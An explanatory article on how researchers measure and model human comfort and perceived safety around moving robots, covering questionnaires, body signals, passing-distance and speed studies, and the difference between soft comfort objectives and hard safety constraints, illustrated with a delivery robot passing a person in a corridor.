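# Learned Models of Human Comfort and Perceived Safety in Robot Motion, and Their Combination with Formal Safety Constraints

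## What is the difference between being safe and feeling safe near a robot?

Researchers fit learned models of human comfort to data on how people react to a moving robot, so that the robot can move in ways people find more comfortable. The data can come from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot or shows how to pass, or from people who rate or compare its movements. Formal safety constraints come from control theory, where engineers try to prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state. A delivery robot or a factory arm may need both, because a robot that never touches anyone can still frighten people nearby.

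Research on physical and perceived safety has been uneven. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 114 papers on how safe people feel around robots, while earlier surveys of robot safety had covered at most 25. Control engineers still mostly work on physical safety, according to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots. It describes an arm that adjusts its safety margin to the uncertainty about where a person's hand will go next. The method cut intrusions into the safety zone about tenfold, but the researchers did not measure how safe anyone felt.

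### Safety, comfort and neighbouring terms

Physical safety is the actual absence of harmful contact or injury. Standards bodies define harm more broadly. Electropedia's entry *harm* (2013), part of the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), includes damage to property and the environment. Some roboticists use a looser standard for safety. Rubagotti and colleagues quote a definition under which a robot is safe if even the worst case leaves a person with only mild contusions.

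A robot can also cause injury through how other people react to it. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* that nine people were hurt in Estonia when a delivery robot entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, a joint statement by researchers who study how robots move among people, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) ask that robots not induce people to injure themselves.

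Perceived safety is a person's judgement of how safe they are near the robot, whatever the real risk. Researchers also call it psychological, mental or subjective safety. Comfort is how at ease a person feels while a robot moves near them; Francis and colleagues describe it as the absence of annoyance and stress. Someone may be sure that a small robot cannot hurt them and still dislike having it follow close behind them.

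Many researchers do not separate perceived safety from comfort. A widely used definition of perceived safety, by Bartneck and colleagues, covers both the danger a person perceives and the comfort they feel. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) asks people whether the robot kept "a safe and comfortable distance", which leaves no clear answer for a person who felt safe but uneasy. Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, instead treat comfort as one of six factors that influence perceived safety. The others are the context of use, experience and familiarity with robots, trust, the sense of control, and how predictable and transparent the robot's actions are. The taxonomy does not claim to show which properties of a robot cause which feelings.

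Social acceptability is whether bystanders judge the robot's behaviour proper. Cutting in front of someone can be improper even if it alarms nobody, and people can object to robots for reasons unrelated to how they move. In March 2026 ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* reported that over 80% of surveyed residents in one Chicago ward opposed delivery robots. Opponents in the city complained that the robots got in pedestrians' way, competed with human couriers and carried cameras. A better trajectory could address only the first complaint. Bystanders do not always separate propriety from safety. In *Robots in the City* (2026), a Korean study with 25 human respondents, a man in his twenties said that a robot on a very narrow road seemed to block the way, "so it did not feel safe".

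Trust is an expectation, based on past events, that a person uses to decide whether to rely on a robot. People can trust a robot to do its task well or trust it not to hurt them, and Rubagotti and colleagues count only the second kind as part of their subject. Comfort is how a person feels during the encounter itself, so someone can trust a robot because of its record and still tense up as it passes.

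Sense of control is the feeling of being in charge of what the robot does. Akalin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people leading a robot on a leash felt less in control, and less safe, when it followed behind them than when it went in front. Similarly, Rubagotti and colleagues report that people felt more confident with a factory arm when they started each operation themselves than when the arm ran on its own. In both experiments, the feeling could change without any change in the risk of injury.

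### Four combinations of danger and feeling

Since the danger and the feeling can vary separately, a person near a robot can be in any of four situations.

A robot that has been tested for safety can still feel less safe to some people than to others. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) had a wheeled robot drive an 11-metre route in a simulated medical evacuation, at speeds from 0.3 to 0.75 metres per second that they had already tested for safety and stability. Of the 61 participants, 30 stood by and watched the robot pass, and rated their safety at an average of 5.46 on a seven-point scale. The other 31 played casualties whom the same robot fetched and carried at the same speeds, and their average was 4.23, close to the middle of the scale.

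A robot can be safe but frightening. Akalin and colleagues give the example of an arm that swings a sharp tool at high speed near a worker. Even if the controller prevents every injury, the worker will be under constant stress. Mobile robots can have the same effect when they move erratically or approach someone, even on a course that rules out a collision. Participants in *Safe Spot* (2024), a study with a four-legged robot, found its changes of direction threatening, and one remarked that it sometimes kept walking and sometimes stopped. Rubagotti and colleagues argue that such continuous stress can damage health, though the damage is harder to see than a bruise.

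Robots that seem safe but are dangerous are harder to document, because people who feel safe rarely report anything until something goes wrong. Prada (2026) covered one such event in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. Lim (2026) reported in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the humanoid was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and its foot hit him in the abdomen during a spinning kick. He reportedly escaped serious injury. Nobody measured how safe the boy felt beforehand, but he probably wasn't afraid, since children do not usually lean towards things that scare them.

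An older experiment on evacuation robots gives more systematic evidence, though more about whether people rely on a robot than whether they feel at ease near it. CBS News reported in 2016 that every volunteer followed a robot's directions in a staged fire, however badly it had performed before. The researchers thought the volunteers saw the robot as an authority. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, calls this overtrust and acknowledges that the influence of people's prior attitudes and of the robot's human likeness remains speculative. Misplaced confidence may also lead people to take more risks. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) cites the case of new drivers, whose crash rates go up after they learn to handle skids, possibly because the training makes them feel safer.

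In the last combination, the robot is both dangerous and frightening. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported a lawsuit by a parking attendant who says a delivery robot knocked her to the ground in a university garage in 2023. Mail.ru's *В США женщина судится с производителем роботов после столкновения на парковке* adds that, by her account, the robot was driving ahead of the 73-year-old when it turned without warning, struck her, and then moved towards her again while she lay on the asphalt. If these allegations are accurate, her fear matched the real risk.

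### Soft objectives and hard constraints

Engineers have to turn these ideas into quantities before a robot can use them. A trajectory is the path a robot takes together with its timing and speed, so two robots that follow the same line across a floor at different speeds have different trajectories. A feature is a measurable property of that motion, such as the smallest gap between robot and person or the robot's speed as it passes. A reward model is a function learned from human data that scores a robot's behaviour. The simplest version multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Learning then means finding weights that give high scores to the movements people preferred.

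A soft objective is a quantity that the robot should improve as far as possible but may trade against others. A hard constraint is a condition that must hold whatever it costs in other respects. Written together, with ξ for the trajectory, the robot's problem is to

maximise R(ξ) − λ·T(ξ), subject to g(ξ, t) ≥ 0 at every moment t.

Here R is the comfort score from the reward model and T is the time the trip takes. The number λ sets how much comfort the robot may give up to save a second. The function g measures how far the robot is from a forbidden situation and is negative inside it. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of the permitted region, are one way to keep g from becoming negative. No weight like λ applies to g, so the robot may not violate this constraint, however much time it would save.

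Francis and colleagues set the problem up differently. They call avoiding harm a minimal requirement, but when they express their principles as an optimisation problem, they list safety as one objective alongside comfort, politeness and the rest, each weighted according to context. The drawback of a weighted sum is that a large enough gain on other objectives will outweigh any finite penalty on collisions, and the optimiser will then choose the trajectory with the collision.

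Engineers usually treat comfort as a soft constraint, partly because it varies so much between people. Rubagotti and colleagues describe an experiment in which 25 people worked beside an arm that adapted its timing to their movements. One group perceived the method as safe and another as unsafe. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), people with visual impairments rated delivery robots at 5.40 out of 7 for safety, with a standard deviation of 1.49. For drones, the average was 4.44 and the standard deviation was 2.06, so some people felt quite safe and others not safe at all. A comfort limit set for the average person in such a group would be wrong for many of the others.

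Measuring perceived safety also introduces error. Researchers rely on questionnaires and on body signals such as heart rate, and Akalin and colleagues found no standard procedure for either. In the evacuation study by Pandey and colleagues, the casualties' average questionnaire rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5 between the first and second trials. Over the same two trials, an index that the researchers had computed from distance and speed and fitted to answers from that questionnaire fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers interpreted the fall as a decline in perceived safety, but the participants' own ratings suggest that perceived safety rose. A robot that treated the index as a hard limit would have been protecting the index rather than people's sense of safety.

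There is also no agreed threshold. One study of industrial arms in the survey by Rubagotti and colleagues concluded that an arm should stay at least 2 metres from people and never exceed 0.5 metres per second, to avoid causing mental strain. But the bystanders in the evacuation study felt fairly safe with a robot that reached 0.75 metres per second. People also accept higher speeds when the robot is further away, so a speed limit means little without a specified distance.

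Avoiding collisions is easier to treat as a hard constraint, because a camera or force sensor can usually detect whether a robot struck someone, and a faster delivery does not make up for an injury. But someone still has to decide which contacts count as harmful before a constraint can forbid them. The IEC, in an entry on electrical energy storage, defines safety as freedom from risk "that is not tolerable" and leaves what is tolerable to be decided case by case. The final draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between robot and person.

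Calling a safety constraint "hard" does not guarantee that a robot will satisfy it. *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026) reports that the delivery-robot maker Avride says on its website that collisions with people or obstacles never happen. A cyclist in Jersey City says that one of the company's robots cut in front of him in October 2025, leaving him with a concussion and a broken collarbone.

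### A delivery robot in a corridor

Both kinds of requirement apply when a delivery robot passes a person standing in a corridor. The robot's software has to set its passing speed and its distance from the person. Later sections return to this example.

Suppose the corridor is 2.4 metres wide. The person stands against one wall and takes up 0.5 metres. The robot is 0.6 metres wide and needs 0.2 metres of clearance from the opposite wall. That leaves a gap of at most 1.1 metres between robot and person. The robot's top speed is 8 kilometres per hour, or about 2.2 metres per second, the same as the robots in Jersey City.

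Even the widest gap puts the robot inside a person's personal zone, which Francis and colleagues describe as reaching out to 1.2 metres, with an intimate zone inside 0.45 metres. They suggest that a delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a guide robot, but that a robot in a narrow corridor may come closer than it otherwise should.

The robot could pass at 2 metres per second with a gap of 0.4 metres, or at 0.5 metres per second with the full 1.1 metres. Over a six-metre stretch, the fast pass takes 3 seconds and the slow one 12. If the person stays still, neither pass involves contact, so the choice only trades comfort against nine seconds of delivery time, and the robot could use a reward model to make it.

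If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs a metre to stop from the fast pass and about 6 centimetres from the slow one. Someone who steps back from the wall without looking may therefore be in real danger only during the fast pass. The robot could also halt before it reaches the person and wait. It would hit nobody, but the parcel would not arrive, and the person might feel that the robot was blocking the way.

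## How is comfort around robots measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

To choose between the fast and the slow pass in the corridor, the delivery robot's designers need to know how each feels to the person by the wall. Researchers can't observe comfort directly, so they infer it from things they can record. Rubagotti and colleagues sort the methods into four families: questionnaires, body signals such as heart rate, behaviour such as the distance people keep, and handheld devices that people operate while the robot moves. Many of the studies they surveyed used only questionnaires, probably because questionnaires cost so little.

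### Questionnaires

Bartneck and colleagues published the five Godspeed questionnaires in 2009, one of which covers perceived safety. After encountering a robot, people rate their emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. With the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), which Carpinella and colleagues introduced in 2017, people judge how well 18 words fit the robot. The words cover warmth, competence and discomfort, and those for discomfort are "aggressive", "awful", "scary", "awkward", "dangerous" and "strange".

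Godspeed therefore measures how a person feels, and RoSAS measures how they perceive the robot. Either score can change for reasons unrelated to the robot's motion. Someone who is late for a meeting may report feeling agitated, and a robot with an odd face may seem strange however gently it drives. People usually fill in these scales once per encounter, so a single score covers the approach, the pass and the departure.

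The Godspeed safety scale also has a technical weakness. Researchers check whether the items of a scale belong together by computing Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score).

If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), alpha for perceived safety was −0.27 because the answers partly cancelled each other. A high score on the surprise item indicates lower perceived safety, whereas a high score on the other two means that the person felt relaxed or calm. After the researchers reversed the scoring of the surprise item, alpha rose to 0.72. They cite earlier studies that made the same correction.

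Reversing items does not always bring alpha up to the usual threshold of 0.7. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020), 38 people judged a robot doing a cleaning task, and alpha was still only 0.63 after the correction. The other Godspeed scales in the study all exceeded 0.7. Surprise may fit badly with the other two items because people can be pleasantly surprised.

A high alpha shows only that a scale's items agree with each other, and they could all be measuring the wrong thing. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* argues that Godspeed covers little besides emotion, and introduces a 12-item alternative that also includes physical vulnerability ("How likely was the robot to cause pain?"), how menacing the robot seems, and how alert the person would be. In a comparison of the two scales, 104 people watched three videos, rated each on both scales, and then ranked the robots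 by danger. The new scale predicted the rankings better, scoring 511 to Godspeed's 607 on a measure of fit where lower is better and a difference of two points is meaningful. It also predicted better when another 124 people ranked the robots by safety instead, scoring 600 to Godspeed's 732.

The three videos were very different, however. In one, a four-legged robot walked towards a person; in another, a robot touched a girl's cheeks; in the third, a large arm turned someone upside down and threw them out of a chair. A scale could distinguish between these and still not detect the difference between two passing distances in a corridor. The researchers partly addressed this with a live test, in which a four-legged robot walked towards 21 people and dropped a screwdriver about a metre in front of them. The average perceived danger was 2.09 when the robot walked at 0.5 metres per second and 2.37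 at 2 metres per second. The difference was small but statistically significant, even though the researchers had told everyone about the safeguards beforehand.

### Body signals

Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, and heart rate rises under stress. People cannot consciously control either response as they can their answers to a questionnaire. Sensors can record both throughout an encounter and pick up a reaction to a single movement. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of wearable robotic limbs, sampled skin conductance 100 times a second. For each phase of the movement, it compared the peak between one and five seconds afterwards with the five seconds before.

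These signals mainly track arousal, the strength of an emotion. They are much less useful for measuring valence, which is whether the emotion is pleasant. Delight at seeing a robot for the first time can therefore look like fear. Kulić and Croft, whose work Rubagotti and colleagues describe, tried to detect valence around a moving robot arm from the muscle that people use to frown. That muscle responds to unpleasant pictures, but they could learn almost nothing from it about reactions to the robot. They had more success with statistical models fitted to each person separately. They also found that they needed to know whether the person was paying attention to the robot, since something else in the room could have caused the reaction.

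Physical effort is another source of error, because muscle contraction changes skin conductance and walking raises heart rate. Rubagotti and colleagues found no study of mobile robots up to 2020 that used body signals. Most of the studies that did use them involved industrial arms, often with people sitting down, which leaves a gap in the evidence on robots among pedestrians. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) accounted for effort by recording older people as they walked without the humanoid robot and using those readings as the baseline for walking with it. With a resting baseline, the effort of walking would have been counted as stress. The study also excluded the stretches in which people turned around.

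### Behaviour and direct input

Cameras can follow people's movements continuously without interrupting them. The most common behavioural measure is the distance people keep from a robot. In a typical stopping-distance test, a person walks towards the robot, or lets it approach, until they want it no closer. In public places, researchers can instead record how far pedestrians swerve, or whether they slow down and wait. Researchers usually treat larger distances and longer detours as signs of unease.

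But people also keep their distance out of politeness or habit, and the width of the corridor limits how far away they can be. Rubagotti and colleagues cite an experiment in which extroverts went closer to an industrial arm than other people did. In the walking study, the researchers treated a short distance to the robot as a sign of trust, though an older person might also stay close to have something to hold on to.

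Francis and colleagues report that some robots had a good record of avoiding collisions around their development team but then ran into visitors. The team had probably learned, without noticing, to keep a collision-free distance. Judging comfort by how smoothly the team moved around the robots would therefore also have measured the team's skill at avoiding them.

With direct input, people report their feelings during the motion. Koay and colleagues gave people a handheld device to indicate their comfort, and Zoghbi and colleagues used a modified joystick. Such a device can show when during a pass someone became uneasy, which a questionnaire at the end cannot. The reading lags behind the feeling because people take time to notice and react, and a steady reading may only mean that they forgot about the device. Holding it also makes people watch the robot more closely than a passer-by would.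 Francis and colleagues similarly argue that the more often researchers ask for feedback, the more they disturb the encounter they want to measure. Only a few of the studies in the survey used such devices.

### The experiment of Akalin and colleagues

In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021) used questionnaires, body signals and facial expressions with the same people, so their results show how far these measures agree. Twenty-seven adults aged 20 to 37 sat and played a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Most were university students from non-technical subjects, and 18 had never seen a real robot. Each participant went through five conditions of three to four minutes and filled in questionnaires after each one.

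In the baseline condition, Pepper asked easy questions and gave neutral feedback. The other four conditions were each meant to lower one feeling:

- **Comfort.** Pepper made disparaging remarks after every answer, even the correct ones.
- **Perceived safety.** Pepper behaved unpredictably. It reported an error, shut down for 30 seconds, then drove to within about 0.6 metres of the participant with an alarm sounding, and opened and closed its hands.
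- **Sense of control.** Pepper came equally close, set arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds.
- **Trust.** Pepper stopped responding to speech and marked correct answers as wrong.

The averages below are on different scales, but a higher number is always better.

| Condition | Comfort (1–7) | Perceived safety (1–5) | Sense of control (1–8) | Trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
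| Baseline | 5.02 | 3.70 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Disparaging remarks | 3.99 | 3.34 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 4.55 | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Persistent demands | 3.56 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Speech failure | 3.41 | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

The unpredictable behaviour did not significantly lower perceived safety from the baseline, although the researchers had intended it to. Perceived safety fell significantly only when the robot pestered people or failed to understand them. Akalin and colleagues suggest that people tolerate brief faults that do not affect the task. Ratings of safety, comfort, control and trust did not differ between the half of participants who met the unpredictable and faulty robot early and the half who met it late. People who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56). The men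 felt safer than the women on average (3.67 against 3.06).

The questionnaires agreed well with each other. Across conditions, a person's perceived safety rose and fell with their comfort (a correlation of 0.78), sense of control (0.72) and trust (0.67). Some of this agreement comes from overlapping wording, because the safety questionnaire itself includes the pairs "uncomfortable–comfortable", "lack in control–in control" and "unreliable–reliable". The correlations therefore don't show whether comfort and perceived safety are separate feelings.

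Heart rate did not follow the ratings. It was highest on average in the baseline, when people felt safest, and then fell over the session. The baseline always came first, and the researchers think the fall may reflect fading novelty. A robot that used a fast pulse as a sign of fear would have wrongly classified the baseline as the least comfortable part of the session. The wristband that recorded the signals also affected how some people behaved. They pressed its button hoping to control the robot, one of them seven times.

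Akalin and colleagues then tried to predict, from the recordings, whether a person had rated a condition above or below their own average for safety. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new observation according to the most similar examples in its training data, was right 79% of the time using skin conductance and the intervals between heartbeats. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between the two classes, was right 70% of the time using the same signals. With facial expressions, the two methods were right only 56% and 57% of the time, little better than chance. The camera stood in a corner rather than in front of the participants, which may have hurt the results for faces. The researchers also had to discard the data of 11 of the 27 participants because the body signals were of poor quality.

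The 79% may also be too high. The researchers computed the features over 60-second windows that moved forward one second at a time, then averaged them over 10-second blocks. Neighbouring observations therefore shared most of their data, and all observations from one person in one condition had the same label. The researchers tested on a quarter of the observations but do not report keeping whole participants out of the training data. If neighbouring observations ended up on both sides of the split, the classifier could score well by matching test observations to similar training observations from the same person a few seconds apart. A delivery robot meets strangers, so a fairer test would train on some participants and predict the ratings of others. It would also vary when the baseline was recorded, so that the classifier could not use the falling heart rate to estimate elapsed time.

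### Virtual reality and flat screens

Many researchers ask people to judge recordings or simulations of robots, because driving a real robot past hundreds of people takes a long time and can be dangerous. The medium could affect the answers. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people pairs of simulated robot trajectories and asked which they preferred. In each pair, a small wheeled robot took two different routes between the same start and goal, past boxes and a person standing still.

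Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times, once in a virtual-reality headset, once on a screen from above, and once on a screen from the standing person's viewpoint, for a total of 2,325 choices across all participants. The order of the three varied at random between participants. People felt more confident about their judgements in virtual reality than with either screen view, and about 81% ranked it the most useful of the three.

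Their choices matched between virtual reality and the video from above in 69.2% of cases, between virtual reality and the first-person video in 68.6%, and between the two videos in 67.0%. Random choices would match half the time. When their choices differed between media, people tended to prefer shorter, straighter routes on the screens, with the robot sometimes passing closer to the person, while in virtual reality they more often chose curved routes that left more room. de Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, because they had not controlled how the two trajectories in a pair differed.

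They conclude that preferences change with the medium. People changed their choices in almost a third of cases, but nobody judged the same pair of routes twice in the same medium, so the medium may not be the reason. Suppose that each person has a fixed preference for every pair but picks the other route 19% of the time, through inattention or because the two are nearly equal. Two of their judgements of the same pair will then match with probability 0.81² + 0.19², or about 69%, even if the medium has no effect. Choices in the two flat-screen views also matched each other no more often than either matched choices in virtual reality, which would be hard to explain if immersion were the main cause.

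The researchers also trained three navigation programs in simulation, each partly on the choices from one medium. The program based on virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the one based on the view from above. This fits the preference for more room in virtual reality, and 13 centimetres would matter in the corridor, where the widest possible gap is 1.1 metres. But a single comparison does not show how much of this difference would remain with new raters or a new training run.

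Repeating a few pairs within each medium would take little effort and would show how inconsistent participants' answers are when the medium stays the same. Until someone does this, de Heuvel and colleagues' advice to use one medium within a dataset is sensible. But following it won't show which medium gives the right answer, because none of the participants stood next to the real robot. Participants' confidence in virtual reality may come from seeing the distances better, or just from enjoying the session more.

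### Who gives the ratings, and when

People who rate videos have to imagine how the encounter would feel. In the danger-scale study, for example, participants answered "as if" they were the person in the video, although the robot could not reach them. Even people in the same building as a robot can judge it differently depending on their role in the encounter, as bystanders and casualties did in the evacuation study by Pandey and colleagues. Francis and colleagues regard reports from people who directly experience the encounter as the gold standard. Where that is too expensive, researchers could collect most ratings from videos and repeat a sample of the encounters live to see how much the video ratings differ from the live ones. Raters also disagree with one another about the same trajectory, which becomes a problem when a robot learns from their ratings.

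The people who volunteer for robot experiments may also like robots more than average. The danger-scale study offers indirect evidence that this would affect ratings. In its four rounds of video ratings, people with more negative attitudes to robots reported more danger, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55, so attitude accounted for about 5% to 30% of the variation. In the live test, which had only 21 participants, the correlation was 0.19 and not significant. These results don't show whether people who dislike robots avoid experiments, but if they do, published averages overstate how comfortable people in general are around robots.

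Many participants are also students, often of technical subjects, who see robots on campus. Researchers at the symposium behind the Francis guidelines said that staff who looked after robots every day forgave the most errors, robot researchers forgave fewer, and people unfamiliar with robots forgave the fewest. These were anecdotes, though Francis and colleagues cite studies that point the same way. Akalin and colleagues addressed part of the problem by recruiting people without a technical background. Researchers can also measure attitudes before the experiment and report results separately for wary and enthusiastic people.

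Another option is to compare each person only with themselves. If an enthusiast rates both corridor passes one point higher than everyone else, the difference between the passes stays the same. This doesn't help if wary people also react more strongly to speed. Field studies avoid volunteer bias by observing pedestrians who didn't sign up, but researchers can't repeat an individual encounter or easily find out why someone stepped aside.

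Ratings given after an encounter depend on memory. Someone who tensed up for half a second as the robot passed may have relaxed by the time they reach the questionnaire, or may remember only the fright. In Akalin and colleagues' experiment, each round of questions took about as long as the condition it covered. Asking more often introduces other errors, because people answer long surveys less reliably and drop out of frequent ones. Researchers usually address these problems by combining methods. *SRL Proxemics*, for example, used skin conductance for individual moments and questionnaires for overall judgements, but did not try to match them second by second.

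Feelings also change with exposure. Francis and colleagues note that people adapt to a robot from the first meeting and react differently on the hundredth encounter than on the tenth. Over time they may accept higher speeds and smaller distances. Falling heart rates in the quiz experiment and rising safety ratings in the second evacuation trial both fit this pattern. A laboratory study of first encounters may therefore overstate how uneasy office workers will be after a month with the same delivery robot. It may describe hospital visitors well, because they are meeting the robot for the first time. Researchers can record how often each person has met the robot, let people get used to it before measuring, or return weeks later. The choice depends on whether the robot will work around the same people every day or people who have never met it.

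### Social acceptability and the Francis guidelines

Measures of comfort don't cover everything that people may object to in a robot's behaviour. Francis and colleagues list eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell where the robot is going), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative to resolve conflicts, and adapting to context. They argue that collisions and damage can show a lack of physical safety, but that judging politeness often requires asking people. They add that a passer-by may care most about discomfort, while someone waiting for a parcel may care more about what the robot will do next.

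Their guidelines recommend different measures at different stages of development. Computed measures, such as collisions, minimum distance to a person and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), come first because they take few resources and can rule out bad programs in simulation. Measures learned from human ratings can help engineers improve a robot's behaviour, though Francis and colleagues did not consider the existing ones ready for general adoption. Once the robot is reliable, researchers should use surveys to test how people experience it. They should check that a survey gives stable results over time and measures what it is meant to measure, and they should report the spread of the answers as well as the average.

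In their guidelines, Francis and colleagues also recommend answer options that fit each question, rather than the same "agree" and "disagree" options throughout. For "How safe was the robot's motion?", the options would run from "unsafe" to "safe", plus one for people to whom the question does not apply.

The corridor example shows why computed measures can't replace people's judgements. Time to collision, one of the recommended measures, is the time until contact if the robot and person keep their present velocities. The person by the wall is standing still and the robot drives past parallel to the wall, so neither the fast pass nor the slow one would lead to contact, and both score the same. Minimum distance distinguishes them, at 0.4 metres for the fast pass and 1.1 metres for the slow one, but it wouldn't change if the robot made the wide pass at four times the speed. Francis and colleagues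 found no convincing way to establish that one such measure is better than another. They recommend reporting several, together with the settings and the context, and collecting large datasets of both computed measures and people's ratings, so that researchers can check how well the two agree.

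## Which features of a robot's motion make people comfortable or uneasy?

Engineers who want a robot to score its own trajectories for comfort must choose which features to include. Many start with the distance to the nearest person, because sensors measure it easily and anthropologists had already studied the distance between people.

### Distance zones between people

The intimate and personal zones in the corridor example, which end at about 0.45 and 1.2 metres, come from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who described four zones around a person in the 1960s. People reserve the intimate zone for those closest to them, the personal zone for friends, and the social zone, which ends at about 3.7 metres, for acquaintances and strangers. The public zone lies beyond that and is the distance speakers keep from an audience. Hall did not mean these figures as strict limits and noted that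 they differ between cultures, but roboticists have often used them as fixed thresholds.

Hall's zones fit people who stand and talk better than people who walk past each other. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which pedestrians watched for collisions about 4.5 metres ahead but aimed to leave only 0.8 metres when they passed someone. At that distance, strangers passing in a corridor routinely enter each other's personal zone.

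In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), 40 people walked up to a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid that stood at about their eye level. They stopped 48 centimetres away on average, close to the inner edge of the personal zone for a full-sized human. If personal space shrank in proportion to height, the robot's zone would run from 16 to 42 centimetres. The robot leaned back when someone came too close, which many found unfriendly, so its behaviour may have influenced where they stopped. According to research summarised in *SensHRPS* (2025), the preferred distance also depends on the robot's direction of movement, face and social role, and people often want more room around taller or more human-like robots.

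People want more space on some sides of them than on others. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human when Passed by a Robot* (2022), an earlier study from Neggers and colleagues' group, found that people were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than when it passed in front, especially if the robot was a humanoid.

### Passing distance

Neggers and colleagues measured how comfort changes with distance by having 32 people walk down a corridor 2.2 metres wide while a Pepper humanoid drove past them at 0.35 metres per second. The passing distance, measured between the centres of robot and person, ranged from 50 to 130 centimetres. Average comfort was 4.12 out of 7 at 50 centimetres and 6.65 at 110. From 90 centimetres on, another 10 centimetres made no significant difference.

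An inverted Gaussian fitted the ratings well. Counting comfort from the bottom of the scale, the formula is

C(d) = a · (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)),

where d is the passing distance, a is the highest comfort that people report and σ sets how far the discomfort extends. For trials in which the robot came closer each time, the fitted values were a = 5.71 and σ = 44.2 centimetres. With these values, an extra 10 centimetres adds about 0.7 points at a distance of 50 centimetres, but only 0.1 at 110. A robot therefore gains little from very wide detours. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006) had reached a similar conclusion from a corridor test with ten people, who disliked a robot in their intimate zone but also thought that very wide avoidance was unnecessary.

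The curve has no step at which discomfort begins, so any minimum distance is a choice. Neggers and colleagues suggest a comfort rating of 6 as an example threshold, which corresponds to 80 centimetres between centres, or about 36 centimetres between the nearest edges. That gap lies inside Hall's intimate zone. Ratings also depended on the preceding trials. For the same distances, they averaged 6.19 when the robot moved further away from trial to trial and 5.64 when it moved closer.

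### Speed

In their second experiment, Neggers and colleagues used an industrial robot 1.21 metres tall and varied its speed between 0.35 and 1.7 metres per second. The 21 participants with usable data were generally less comfortable at higher speeds. Distance accounted for 26% of the variation in the ratings and speed for 9%, but these shares depend on the ranges tested. A test with faster robots and less variation in distance could give speed the larger share.

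Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *No Need for Speed?*, tested a delivery robot at up to 3.1 metres per second. People stood in a corridor beside an open door and stepped through it once the approaching robot made them uncomfortable. The number of participants is given as 26 in the body of the paper but 11 in the abstract. The table shows their average ratings out of 7 and the robot's average distance when they stepped aside. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the time left before the robot would have reached them.

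| Speed (m/s) | Comfort | Perceived safety | Distance (m) | Time left (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.48 | 6.33 | 1.48 | 3.3 |
| 0.89 | 5.77 | 5.73 | 2.02 | 2.3 |
| 1.34 | 5.31 | 5.10 | 2.40 | 1.8 |
| 1.79 | 4.27 | 4.08 | 3.15 | 1.8 |
| 2.24 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.36 | 1.5 |
| 2.68 | 3.27 | 3.12 | 4.30 | 1.6 |
| 3.13 | 2.84 | 2.60 | 4.56 | 1.5 |

Perceived safety fell with every increase in speed, but comfort was slightly higher at 0.89 metres per second than at 0.45. In the industrial experiment, people were most comfortable with the slowest robot when it passed at 60 centimetres, but at larger distances they also preferred a faster speed, 0.8 metres per second. Neggers and colleagues suggest that people may have found it awkward to wait for the slowest robot, or may have wondered why it was moving so slowly when they had seen it go faster.

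Song and colleagues also asked people to choose their favourite speed after watching videos of all seven. The average choice was 1.6 metres per second, slightly above normal walking pace. Some people said the slow robots felt weird or seemed faulty. A robot can be too slow for comfort, although nobody in these experiments felt safer with a faster one.

### Time to collision

When the robot moved at walking speed or faster, people stepped aside 1.5 to 1.8 seconds before it would have reached them (last column of the table), even though the distance at which they did so almost doubled across those speeds. They may have been judging the time left, which depends on both distance and speed.

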